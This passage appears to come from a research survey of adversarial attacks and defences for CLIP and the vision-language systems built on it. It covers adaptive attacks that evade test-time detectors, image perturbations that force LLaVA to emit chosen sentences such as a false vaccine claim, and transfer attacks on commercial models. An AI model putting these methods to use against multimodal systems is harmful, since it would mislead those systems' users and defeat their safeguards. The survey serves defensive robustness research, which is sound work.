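| Adapted TeCoA | 10 | None | 10.29 | 83.1% | 27.5% |
| MAT | 2 | BERT-Attack | 8.79 | 83.7% | 37.5% |
| MAT, stronger image attack | 10 | BERT-Attack | 17.22 | 79.9% | 38.5% |
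| MAT, simple word edits | 2 | Random edits | 3.58 | 86.2% | 35.5% |

MAT takes about as long as the image-only methods because it uses two PGD steps instead of ten. With ten, it takes twice as long, and the extra steps raise robustness by one point but lower accuracy on unaltered captions by nearly four.

The text changes in the last row come from EDA, a program that swaps, inserts or deletes words at random or replaces them with synonyms. EDA doesn't search for the most harmful change, yet the model is only two points less robust and trains in less than half the time. Under BERT-Attack alone, the two versions are practically equal (72.3% and 72.2%). Waseda and colleagues explain that simple edits already cover most of what a one-word attack can do. Adversarial training of the text side may therefore not need a computationally heavy search for harmful edits, at least against attacks this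 small.

The choice of image attack matters much more than the choice of text attack. If MAT's image step pushes the image away from its own original embedding instead of away from the caption, the result under SGA falls from 37.5% to 16.2%. The same substitution on the text side lowers it only to 33.3%. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) criticises earlier joint training for altering all inputs indiscriminately, and proposes VARMAT, which accounts for how vulnerable each input is.

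### Why extra captions help

A photograph usually has many correct captions. The same one might be captioned "a man with glasses" or "a man wears an orange hat and glasses". Training on only the shorter caption doesn't teach the model to preserve the hat in its embedding under attack. MAT normally trains on only the first of each image's five captions, because images on the web rarely come with more than one. Waseda and colleagues call the version with additional captions or images MAT+.

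Adding the other four human-written captions raised CLIP's result under SGA on Flickr30K from 36.4% to 45.6%. Adding four captions written by InternVL, a large vision-language model, instead raised it to 40.3%. The researchers asked InternVL for a detailed description, the main object, the background, and the picture's style or mood. Captions about background or style match the picture less well than full descriptions do, which probably limits their value.

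Generated images helped less. New images that Stable Diffusion generated from the captions gave 37.9%, and its modified versions of the original photographs gave 39.3%. Random distortions of shape and colour gave 35.6%, slightly worse than no additions. Waseda and colleagues argue that useful additions must match the image or caption they are paired with, differ from the original, and still resemble the original data. Images can vary in many more ways than sentences, so a generated image can easily differ from the original but fail to resemble the original data. Adding more human captions kept improving robustness, but adding more than two modified images per photograph could reduce it.

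ALBEF is an exception. On Flickr30K, modified images raised its caption retrieval under the SGA attack from 47.1% to 55.2%, while the human captions raised it only to 52.9%.

The human captions also come from the same collection as the test captions and probably share their style, an advantage that web data cannot offer. Some of the benefit comes from having more data. In a controlled test, Waseda and colleagues began with 30,000 COCO pairs and added two modified images and two human captions for each pair. The next table gives caption retrieval results for CLIP.

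| Training data | Unaltered | Under SGA |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 original pairs | 45.0% | 10.8% |
| Plus the additions, paired only with each other | 50.2% | 15.5% |
| Plus the additions, paired with the originals | 54.6% | 16.3% |
| 90,000 original pairs | 53.9% | 16.1% |

The extra captions and images accounted for 4.7 of the 5.5 points gained under attack. The other 0.8 came from giving each image several captions and each caption several images, rather than pairing the additions with each other. MAT+ is useful in practice because adding two captions and two modified images per photograph worked about as well as tripling the number of photographs. Generating captions or images for COCO took about three days, but a defender has to do it only once.

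### LEAF: training against changed letters

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, chose a smaller kind of text change. Their method, LEAF, applies FARE's idea to the text encoder:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{T'}\;\lVert g_\theta(T')-g_0(T)\rVert_2^2$$

Here g_0 is the original text encoder, g_θ is the encoder being trained, and T′ differs from T by at most k inserted, deleted or replaced characters. Training uses k = 1. The new encoder learns to give a mistyped caption the same embedding that the original encoder gives the correct caption.

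To find a harmful character quickly, LEAF tries a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position where the embedding moves furthest. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most harmful one. This takes 3.2 seconds for 128 sentences, against 118 seconds for the strong version of Charmer, an earlier attack that searches more thoroughly. In a short trial, training with LEAF gave almost the same robustness as training with Charmer (59.8% against 60.2%).

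Changing even one letter can change a sentence's meaning. Unrestricted attacks turned "bear" into "beer" and "stop" into "shop", and an image generator then correctly drew what the altered text described. LEAF therefore rejects any change that produces a new English word. Training without this rule made the encoder slightly more robust to altered text (66.3% against 63.2%) but lowered its zero-shot accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures from 72.6% to 65.5%. In a sample of ten ImageNet categories, learning to treat words like "bear" and "beer" alike had also moved the category sentences' embeddings closer together, making the categories harder to tell apart.

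The next table shows results for combinations of original and robust encoders in CLIP ViT-L/14. AG-News is a set of news texts on four topics, and CLIP classifies each text by matching it with a picture that represents a topic. The attack on ImageNet changes pixels by up to 2/255, and the attack on AG-News changes one character.

| Image encoder | Text encoder | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked | AG-News, unaltered | AG-News, attacked |
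|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| FARE | Original | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Original | LEAF | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| FARE | LEAF | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Each encoder protects only its own input. Because both learn to match CLIP's original embeddings, a defender can train them separately and then use them together.

LEAF also makes image search more robust. Abad Rocamora and colleagues changed two characters in each COCO query to move it towards an unrelated text. The share of queries that returned the correct image first fell from 49.1% to 30.7% with the original encoders, but only from 48.7% to 40.2% when both encoders were robust. The loss on unaltered queries was larger for a bigger model, OpenCLIP ViT-g/14, where the share fell from 60.6% to 56.0%.

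None of these tests changes the image and the text together. Abad Rocamora and colleagues acknowledge that an attack optimised over both might still succeed against two encoders trained separately.

### Competing claims to be first

Waseda and colleagues describe MAT as the first defence against joint attacks in vision-language tasks. Zhou and colleagues describe MMCoA as the first comprehensive study of defences against image, text and joint attacks. MMCoA appeared about a month earlier, trained both encoders, and included a retrieval test under Co-Attack, so it has the better claim to being first on joint attacks in general. MAT went further on captions. It trained on them and covered retrieval, grounding and caption writing with three models.

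MMCoA fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder on altered words in 2024. Abad Rocamora and colleagues later called LEAF the first adversarial fine-tuning study of that encoder, but this is true only for changes to characters.

The more serious consequence is that the methods have hardly been compared. Waseda and colleagues tested MAT against FARE and TeCoA on the grounds that no defence against joint attacks existed. In 2026, Cui and colleagues tested eight image-only defences against text and joint attacks but left out MMCoA, MAT and LEAF. The published figures aren't directly comparable, because MMCoA's COCO result comes from a model trained on ImageNet and MAT's from a model trained on COCO.

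### Is one changed word a sufficient test?

MMCoA and MAT limit the attacker to one replaced token, and attack papers such as *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) still use the same limit. A real attacker has no reason to stop at one word, and Ren and colleagues found that SimVLA was much more successful when it could change a second. In some tests of MMCoA, Zhou and colleagues raised the image budget to 4/255 but kept the text limit at one token. LEAF was tested more broadly against its own kind of attack, with up to five changed characters. It outperformed the original encoder throughout, although the original's score was already close to zero at four changes.

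MAT is also trained and tested on much the same text attack, since SGA chooses its words with BERT-Attack. The version trained on random edits did almost as well without having seen those substitutions, which is some reassurance. A stricter test would still use paraphrases, added phrases and typing errors, and would let the attacker search for whatever MAT handles worst.

The one-word limit is also too generous to the attacker in one respect, because changing a single word can make a caption false. Abad Rocamora and colleagues left word replacements out of their study for this reason, citing an earlier finding that 56.5% of one method's altered sentences had changed meaning. If BERT-Attack changes "red coat" to "blue coat" in a caption, MAT's loss rewards CLIP for matching the picture with the false caption. A model could then score well under attack by becoming less sensitive to colour.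 This weakness would barely affect its Flickr30K score, because the captions in that dataset usually differ in many words, and ignoring one adjective rarely changes which caption fits best.

This worry is more than theoretical, because in LEAF's trial without the English-word rule, training on captions with changed meanings lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by seven points. To check MAT and MMCoA for the same damage, researchers could give each defended model a photograph with two captions that differ only in one key word, such as "red" or "blue", and count how often the model scores the correct caption higher.

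## Do defences applied at test time hold up?

Test-time defences often help against images optimised to fool undefended CLIP, but they do much worse when the attacker designs the attack around them. In tests at 4/255, ordinary PGD left CLIP 16% accurate with a defence called TTC and 77% accurate with another, ATAC. Attacks designed for these defences lowered those figures to 1% and 7%.

### Why so many appeared in 2025 and 2026

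A test-time defence acts when the model receives a picture. The operator needs no adversarial training and keeps the original CLIP, with most of its accuracy on unaltered pictures. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* presents one such defence and gives a typical motive for it, that fine-tuning depends on labelled data, which limits its use in zero-shot settings. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) compared a new test-time defence with seven earlier ones, six of them from 2025 or 2026.

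The reported results are also impressive. The table shows figures that Fu and Zhang collected for CLIP with a ViT-B/32 encoder under ten-step PGD at 1/255, along with averages calculated from those figures.

| Defence | Oxford Pets, unaltered | Oxford Pets, attacked | Nine datasets, unaltered | Nine datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 1.0% | 59.6% | 2.4% |
| TeCoA (fine-tuning) | 62.1% | 38.4% | 33.9% | 21.1% |
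| AOM | 85.2% | 51.4% | 56.7% | 34.7% |
| TTC | 83.4% | 57.9% | 58.6% | 38.7% |
| COLA | 87.9% | 77.2% | 62.0% | 46.2% |

COLA appears to double TeCoA's accuracy on attacked pet images with no loss on unaltered ones, but the TeCoA model in this table was weakly trained, with two PGD steps on Tiny-ImageNet. When Cui and colleagues trained on ImageNet for the same budget, TeCoA reached 38.43% under attack across 16 datasets and TRAG reached 44.39%.

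### TTC: a counterattack on the incoming picture

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, introduced test-time counterattack (TTC), which they describe as the first test-time defence for CLIP. It relies on an observation they call "false stability". They added random noise n to a picture x and measured how far the embedding moved, relative to its length:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{\lVert f(x+n)-f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

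The embeddings of attacked pictures moved unusually little with noise of 1/255 or 4/255, but disproportionately far with much stronger noise. Xing and colleagues reason that PGD has already pushed the picture along the directions that affect the embedding most, and that random noise contains very little of those directions. This argument is loose, because random noise also contains little of any particular direction when the picture is unaltered. The main evidence is the measurements, which are averages over 100 pictures per dataset.

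TTC uses this difference to decide when to intervene:

1. It adds random noise of up to 4/255 to the picture and calculates ρ.
2. If ρ is at least 0.2, it treats the picture as unattacked and passes it to CLIP with the noise still in it.
3. If ρ is below 0.2, it uses PGD to find a change that moves the embedding as far as possible from its current position:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 4/255}\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert_2$$

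4. It takes a weighted average of the initial noise and the change after each PGD step, then adds the result to the picture. With two steps, the last change gets 87% of the weight.

An attacker could use the same objective to disrupt a clean picture. TTC applies it to a picture whose embedding is presumably already wrong. However, moving the embedding away from its current position does not guarantee a correct answer, because nothing in the objective identifies what the picture shows.

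Against attacks of strength 1/255, TTC raised average accuracy on attacked pictures from 2.70% to 39.17% across 16 datasets, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 61.51% to 59.75%. Against attacks of strength 4/255, Xing and colleagues used five counterattack steps instead of two and reached 20.63% on attacked pictures. On ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 59.69% without TTC to 49.39% with two steps and 34.00% with five.

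Accuracy depends heavily on the threshold for ρ. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.05 lets most attacked pictures through without a counterattack, and robust accuracy at 1/255 drops to 4.56%. Raising it to 0.4 increases robust accuracy to 44.52%, but accuracy on unaltered pictures falls to 47.75%. *TTP* (2025) reports that the stability test identifies attacked pictures poorly and does not generalise well across datasets and model architectures.

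### Adjusting prompts and correcting embeddings

R-TPT adjusts the text prompt separately for each picture. It makes altered copies of the picture (64 in one test) and tunes the prompt so that CLIP's predictions for individual copies become more decisive. It then combines the predictions, giving more weight to copies whose embeddings lie close to others. *TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also tunes prompts for each picture, but on both the image and text sides. Su and Balogh (2025) point out in *ATAC* that R-TPT can fail because CLIP can be decisive about a wrong answer, and the embeddings of misclassified copies can lie close together.

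Other defences correct the image embedding instead of changing the prompts. CLIPure moves it towards embeddings that are more likely for ordinary pictures, using either a diffusion model or cosine similarity to estimate that likelihood. AOM adds random noise to several copies of the picture, averages their embeddings, and moves the original embedding towards this average and slightly beyond it.

COLA maps the image embedding into the space spanned by the category sentences' embeddings. It then uses optimal transport, a way of matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost, to compare image and text. The mapping removes changes unrelated to any category, but these changes do not affect which category wins. If P is the projection onto the full span of the text embeddings t, then

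$$t\cdot Pr=t\cdot r$$

for any image embedding r. The projection therefore leaves the ranking of the categories unchanged. Any gain must come from dropping some of the text directions as well, or from the transport step.

ATAC also works on the embedding, but uses the picture's response to simple alterations. It flips the picture once and rotates it by 15 and 30 degrees each way, which gives five copies. For each copy, it calculates the shift d in the embedding, and then the average shift:

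$$d_i=f(x_i)-f(x),\qquad \bar d=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}d_i$$

Flipping or rotating an attacked picture partly undoes the attack, so the embeddings of the altered copies tend to shift in a common direction, back towards the right answer. The shifts for an unattacked picture are more scattered. If the average cosine between the individual shifts and the mean shift d̄ exceeds 0.85, ATAC moves the embedding in the common direction by replacing f(x) with f(x) + 7d̄. Su and Balogh print the subtraction that defines each shift the other way round, which would move the embedding away from the copies. This is presumably a mistake, since they describe the shifts as pointing towards recovery. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* also bases a defence on the finding that attacked pictures shift in one dominant direction.

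The defence in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (CSR; Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead blurs the picture to remove fine detail and compares the embeddings before and after. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, CSR leaves the picture unchanged. Otherwise, it takes three PGD steps that move the picture's embedding closer to that of the blurred picture and further from its current position. This gives the correction the target that TTC lacks. In tests with a ViT-B/16 encoder at 1/255, CSR averaged 58.1% accuracy on attacked pictures, compared with 51.2% for R-TPT and 24.5% for TTC.

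### Better results under attack than without one

Some of these results are too high to be worst-case accuracy. An attacker can always submit a picture unchanged, so worst-case accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on unaltered pictures. Yet at 4/255, ATAC averaged 80.94% on attacked pictures from 13 datasets and only 60.20% on unaltered ones. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 86.27% and 52.65%.

Su and Balogh offer a convincing explanation. Ordinary PGD uses the correct label to decide where to push the embedding, so the shift points away from the right answer. A defence that estimates and reverses the shift can recover the label, even for images that CLIP misclassified before the attack. They tested this by varying how much the attack depended on the label. The table gives ATAC's average accuracy on six datasets.

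| Attack | ATAC's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD at 4/255 | 81.36% |
| PGD at 127.5/255 | 88.74% |
| PGD that stops at the first wrong answer | 54.13% |
| PGD that moves the embedding without using a label | 37.51% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong label | 35.44% |

None of these attacks was designed to evade ATAC, yet three of them either more than halved its accuracy or came within about 14 points of halving it. Just stopping early lowered its accuracy by 27 points. CSR shows a similar pattern. On SUN397 scenes, it scored 66.3% under attack and 63.0% without one. On ImageNet at 4/255, its accuracy fell from 60.1% under an attack on the correct label to 45.0% under a targeted attack.

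ReACT-CLIP, the defence by Malik and colleagues, was slightly more accurate against larger changes, scoring 58.47% under PGD at 1/255 and 61.04% at 4/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise when the attacker is allowed larger changes, because smaller ones are still allowed. Malik and colleagues explain that weak attacks are harder to distinguish from unaltered pictures and that the defence leaves some of them uncorrected, so an attacker who knew this would choose the weaker attack.

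### Did the attacker know about the defence?

In most of these tests, the attacker knew CLIP's weights but not what the defender would do to the picture. Xing and colleagues state this assumption. Malik and colleagues use the same setting and say it was also used for TTC, AOM and three other defences. They argue that it is realistic because attackers can download CLIP but may not know how a particular user defends it.

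This makes comparisons with fine-tuning unequal. TeCoA and FARE put the defence into the weights, so an attacker with full access to the model automatically attacks the defence as well. Xing and colleagues therefore tested the fine-tuned models against attacks that targeted their defences, but did not test TTC that way.

Nie and colleagues seem to have used the easier test for both kinds of defence. The table shows accuracy on unaltered pictures and then under AutoAttack at 4/255, using a ViT-B/16 encoder on 16 datasets in four groups.

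| Defence | General objects | Fine-grained categories | Scenes | Specialised images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% / 0.0% | 76.2% / 0.0% | 40.3% / 0.0% | 39.2% / 0.0% |
| FARE (fine-tuning) | 66.6% / 65.4% | 59.7% / 55.2% | 26.0% / 24.2% | 28.0% / 27.6% |
| TTC | 73.3% / 0.6% | 59.7% / 0.0% | 28.9% / 0.0% | 35.8% / 0.3% |
| R-TPT | 78.5% / 28.4% | 76.7% / 42.8% | 41.7% / 26.4% | 38.1% / 23.2% |
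| CSR | 78.7% / 66.4% | 74.8% / 60.3% | 39.8% / 34.2% | 39.0% / 32.6% |

FARE loses almost no accuracy here, although Cui and colleagues measured only 17.88% accuracy for it at this budget. The most likely explanation is that Nie and colleagues computed the attacked pictures on the original CLIP and then gave them to FARE. If so, fine-tuning also protects very well against an attacker who doesn't know about it, and CSR's main advantage is its higher accuracy on unaltered pictures.

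TTC fails almost completely in this table, even though the attack was not adapted to it. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, also found TTC fragile. On Caltech101, its accuracy fell from 78.8% against a single PGD step at a budget of 1/255 to 26.3% against 100 steps at 4/255. They attribute this fragility to TTC's reliance on the embedding of the attacked image and on a stability test that is a poor indicator of how severe the attack is.

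How far TTC's accuracy falls depends on the set-up. Malik and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 23.56% across nine datasets under AutoAttack at 4/255. They used ViT-B/32 and did not attack images that CLIP already misclassified. The next table gives more of their AutoAttack results.

| Defence | Unaltered | 1/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 60.12% | 32.44% | 23.56% | 6.12% |
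| AOM | 51.86% | 56.41% | 52.47% | 17.14% |
| MAC (Kim and Um) | 65.23% | 25.21% | 34.81% | 10.13% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 64.59% | 57.85% | 60.84% | 58.96% |

ReACT-CLIP holds up against large perturbations because it estimates how much correction each picture needs instead of applying a fixed amount. But AutoAttack, though strong, was aimed at undefended CLIP, so this result doesn't show whether the defence would withstand an attack adapted to it.

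### Attacks designed for the defence

Xing and colleagues describe in an appendix how an attacker could take TTC into account. Instead of maximising the loss on the submitted picture, PGD would maximise the loss after the counterattack. To keep this affordable, it would approximate the counterattack by one step:

$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\Big(f\big(x'+\delta_0+\eta\,\nabla_\delta\lVert f(x'+\delta_0)-f(x')\rVert\big),\,y\Big)$$

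Here δ₀ is the random starting noise, η is the step size and y is the correct label. They say this may break TTC but report no results for it.

Su and Balogh ran adaptive attacks on TTC and ATAC at 4/255 on six datasets. Against ATAC, their "Lure" attack makes the shifts agree so that ATAC applies its correction. It searches for a picture that CLIP still misclassifies after that correction. The "Avoid" attack keeps the shifts scattered so that ATAC leaves the wrong embedding uncorrected. The attacks account for ATAC's flips and rotations by averaging the loss over its alterations.

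For TTC, Lure is designed to limit how far the counterattack moves the embedding, while Avoid raises both that distance and the classification loss. Su and Balogh credit Lure to a paper by Xing and colleagues, but the formula in that paper raises the classification loss and has no term for reducing the distance.

| Defence | Ordinary PGD | Lure | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.46% | 1.28% | 2.78% |
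| ATAC | 76.67% | 7.21% | 24.25% |

The accuracies for individual datasets are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests small samples, but the drops are far too large to be sampling noise. On Oxford Pets, Lure lowered ATAC's accuracy from 87.46% to 10.83% and TTC's from 24.64% to zero.

Su and Balogh argue that ATAC keeps "nontrivial" robustness and takes more computation to attack. An attack took about 0.65 seconds per picture on ATAC, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 seconds on TTC, but the extra half-second would hardly deter someone who wants to alter one picture. ATAC's 7.21% is also well below the 17.88% for FARE and 22.18% for TRAG that Cui and colleagues measured with the same budget and encoder size, though on different datasets. Once the attacker knows the defence, fine-tuning appears to protect CLIP better than ATAC does.

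### CLIP-MAD and the assumption it exploits

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, presented at ICML in 2026, found that six recent state-of-the-art test-time defences fail under basic adaptive attacks, and that earlier tests had substantially overestimated their robustness. The paper traces the problem to a common assumption that some measurement separates attacked pictures from unaltered ones and can be used to decide when to change CLIP's answer.

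Several of the defences above include such a measurement, and so does BaP, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Backdoor as Probe*. BaP edits one layer of CLIP so that attacked pictures produce a strong signal in a direction the defender has chosen. It then corrects any picture whose signal exceeds a threshold.

| Defence | What it measures | When it treats a picture as attacked |
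|---|---|---|
| TTC | Movement of the embedding under weak noise | Below 0.2 |
| CSR | Similarity of the embedding before and after blurring | Below 0.85 |
| ATAC | Agreement between shifts under flips and rotations | Above 0.85 |
| ReACT-CLIP | Growth in movement from weak to stronger noise, plus change in the class probabilities | 0.7 or more |
| BaP | Signal along the planted direction | 1.93 or more |

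In general terms, a defence of this kind calculates a measurement m(x) and leaves CLIP's answer alone if m(x) falls in the range typical of unaltered pictures. The attacker can then solve

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad m(x+\delta)\in\text{the unaltered range}$$

If one of the solutions is a picture that CLIP misclassifies, the defence passes on the wrong answer. TTC would add random noise to such a picture, but in Xing and colleagues' test at 1/255, noise alone raised robust accuracy only from 2.70% to 3.86%.

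Ordinary PGD doesn't search for such pictures. It keeps raising the loss after CLIP has made a mistake, so its pictures may look much more distinctive than an attack requires. A defender who uses them to set a threshold can recognise ordinary PGD but may miss other harmful pictures. CLIP-MAD ("Manipulating Assumed Difference") generates attacked pictures that violate the assumed difference. It avoids the heavy computation of full gradients and can be added to existing attacks. Across 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of the defences it was used against.

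ATAC's correction is a weak point, as well as the measurement. ATAC retained 24.25% accuracy when the attacker avoided the correction but only 7.21% when the attacker triggered it. Even a perfect detector would therefore not protect ATAC unless the correction also withstood an adaptive attack.

Evading the measurement may use up the attacker's budget. Nie and colleagues found that attacks restricted to coarse patterns, which survive blurring, needed changes of about 16/255 to do as much damage as fine patterns at 2/255. This suggests that CSR will be hard to evade with some attacks. But an attacker can still use some fine patterns as long as the similarity stays above 0.85. Nie and colleagues also found that the assumption can fail even when the attacker knows nothing about CSR. CSR's accuracy was 3.7% against an attack that altered the picture's colours as a whole. That attack fell outside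 the usual pixel budget, so the result doesn't show how well CSR would work against CLIP-MAD at 4/255.

The newest defences have not been shown to withstand attacks that take the defence into account either. Malik and colleagues tested ReACT-CLIP with PGD, AutoAttack and the older Carlini–Wagner attack, all computed before the defence acts. Wang and colleagues report that BaP raised average accuracy across 16 datasets from 1.0% to 52.3% at 1/255, again under ordinary PGD. A convincing test would give CLIP-MAD, or an attack like Lure, full knowledge of the defence's measurement, threshold and correction.

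For now, the high figures are best read as showing protection against someone who attacks plain CLIP and does not adjust to the defence. That protection has some value, because an attacker who spreads altered pictures widely may not tailor them to every system that receives them. The defences protect much less against someone who targets a particular service, especially since the code for several of them is public.

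### Time per image

Test-time defences reduce training but add computation for every picture. Nie and colleagues timed several on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and Su and Balogh timed others on an RTX A6000. The table shows both sets of results converted to milliseconds per picture.

| Defence | Nie and colleagues | Su and Balogh |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| CSR | 15.2 | not tested |
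| ATAC | not tested | 18.4 |
| TTC | 35.2 | 20.7 |
| R-TPT | 176.3 | 916.3 |

CSR takes 4.2 milliseconds for unaltered pictures and 26.2 for attacked ones, because it skips the correction when the blur test finds nothing unusual. Its figure in the table is the average of the two. ATAC needs only extra runs of the image encoder, not gradients. R-TPT is by far the slowest defence in the table. Kim and Um explain that tuning a prompt for each picture prevents batch processing and takes a lot of memory, because the system has to store gradients.

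Fine-tuning an encoder takes computing time once and adds none per picture, so over enough pictures it takes less time than a test-time defence. Cui and colleagues trained TRAG in 4.1 hours on two consumer graphics cards. At the speeds Nie and colleagues measured, R-TPT would add that much computing time after about 170,000 pictures, TTC after about 930,000, and CSR after about 37 million if no picture triggered its correction.

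## What happens to larger systems that reuse CLIP's image encoder?

LLaVA and similar systems get all their information about a picture from an image encoder, so an altered picture that misleads the encoder usually misleads the language model too. Swapping in an adversarially trained encoder blocks many of these attacks. The most robust encoders so far were adversarially trained on web-scale image-text data, but a developer has to retrain parts of the system to use them.

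### From image patches to words

LLaVA-1.5 uses OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, which divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 patches. Zero-shot classification needs a single embedding for the whole picture, but LLaVA takes one vector z for each patch. A small trained network P, the projection, converts these into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. The language model then writes its answer y one token at a time:

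$$p(y\mid x,q)=\prod_{t}p\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,q,\,P(z_1(x)),\dots,P(z_{576}(x))\big)$$

In this formula, x is the picture and q is the user's question. The language model receives the picture only as the encoder's vectors, so if an attacker makes those vectors resemble those of another picture, the model has no other information about the picture to check them against.

OpenFlamingo combines the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA with a different language model, connecting the two through cross-attention. Schlarmann and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between these systems. They altered COCO pictures by up to 4/255 to spoil OpenFlamingo's captions, then gave them to LLaVA, whose CIDEr score fell from 115.5 on ordinary pictures to 25.5. Pictures altered to attack LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3.

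With full access to LLaVA, an attacker can choose its exact output. Schlarmann and colleagues picked six sentences, including advice to sell stocks and a false claim about vaccines, and attacked 25 pictures for each. With pixel changes limited to 2/255, LLaVA produced the chosen sentence for all 150 pictures. The attack took 10,000 iterations per picture and was much less successful with 500. Other researchers have used altered pictures to get around language models' safety training.

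### X-Transfer: one pattern for every picture

An attacker may not know which encoder a product contains. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, therefore computed a single pixel pattern δ that works across many encoders and can be added to any picture. They minimised

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 12/255$$

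where the f's are image encoders from a collection of 16, 32 or 64 public CLIP variants. To save time, each step uses only the k encoders with the highest values of

$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

R_i is a running average of how similar the original and altered embeddings still are in encoder i, n_i is how often the search has used that encoder, and n is the total number of selections. The first term favours encoders that the pattern does not yet mislead, and the second favours encoders that the search has rarely used. With a collection of 16 encoders, using one per step worked about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8.

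The pattern built from 64 encoders removed an average of 75.6% of zero-shot accuracy on nine CLIP-type encoders outside the collection. The table shows how much of the original score each of four larger systems lost to the same pattern. OK-VQA and VizWiz are sets of questions about pictures.

| System | Image encoder | COCO captions | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 64.1% | 53.7% | 67.3% |
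| OpenFlamingo | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 53.3% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 29.6% | 31.5% | 40.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 28.6% | 17.6% | 4.0% |

BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 use the same type of encoder, but the attack cut BLIP-2's VizWiz score by 67.3% and MiniGPT-4's by only 4.0%, so the encoder alone doesn't determine the damage. The rest of the system and the image size may also matter. Huang and colleagues computed the adversarial pattern at 224 by 224 pixels and stretched it to 364 for BLIP-2 and 448 for MiniGPT-4, which may have weakened it.

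An attacker can also compute patterns that pull every picture towards a chosen text. With these patterns applied, LLaVA's captions for COCO pictures had an average BLEU-4 score of 14.2 out of 100 against the target text. BLEU-4 counts shared sequences of up to four words, so a caption with the right content in different words can score low. In two examples, the attack conveyed visible objects better than a statement. LLaVA described a shark flying over a city when the target was a great white shark flying over a bridge, but it described a city with luggage and bags when the target was a threat to destroy the user's belongings.

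### AnyAttack: generating changes on demand

In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a network to produce targeted changes without a new search for each picture. CLIP's ViT-B/32 encodes a target picture, and the network turns the embedding into a pixel change of up to 16/255. The network learns to produce changes that give an unrelated picture the target's embedding. This training needs no labels, so they could use LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web pictures with captions. They then fine-tuned the network on smaller datasets, in some versions with two extra encoders trained on ImageNet.

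With the extra encoders, AnyAttack made CLIP's ViT-L/14 rank a caption of the target picture first for 12.0% of altered COCO pictures and in the top ten for 47.4%. It had less effect on BLIP, whose weights do not come from CLIP, and moved BLIP's captions only slightly towards the target. BLIP's captions for the altered pictures scored a CIDEr of 13.0 against the target's captions, while good captions of ordinary COCO pictures can score above 100. The score was 6.1 without the extra encoders and 3.4 for an older attack.

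Zhang and colleagues also asked two commercial models whether the target text fitted each of 100 altered pictures. Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the text at least "partially relevant" for 31% of the pictures, and GPT-4o mini did so for 38%. This is a lenient standard, but the models gave such ratings to at most 2% of pictures made with the older attack, so they rarely matched unrelated text to a picture by chance.

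### Tests on commercial models in 2026

Newer attacks succeed far more often. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), Nie, Zhang and colleagues tested O-Attack on ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. They altered each picture to resemble a target picture, using only three public CLIP encoders and no queries to the commercial models. An attack counted as successful if a language model rated the similarity between the commercial model's captions for the altered picture and the target above 0.5. O-Attack's success rate averaged 77.1% at 16/255, compared with 36.2% for M-Attack, an earlier method using the same three encoders.

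Commercial developers don't usually reveal which image encoders they use, but O-Attack doesn't require the attacked system to contain CLIP. It matches the altered picture to a target picture in several late layers of each encoder it uses, whereas most earlier attacks used only the final output. When Nie and colleagues compared how different encoders represent the same 1,000 pictures, some of CLIP's late layers resembled those of InternVL-3.5, a different vision-language model, more closely than the final layers did. O-Attack may therefore exploit features that many encoders learn, so replacing CLIP with another undefended encoder may offer little protection.

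O-Attack needs fairly large changes to the image. Its average success rate on six of the models fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. On one of the six, Kimi K2.5, it succeeded only 25% of the time at 8/255. Schlarmann and colleagues judged that an attentive user might notice a change of 4/255, so we can't infer much from these results about truly invisible changes. The larger changes may also help explain why O-Attack transfers so much better than SGA, which could change the image by only 2/255.

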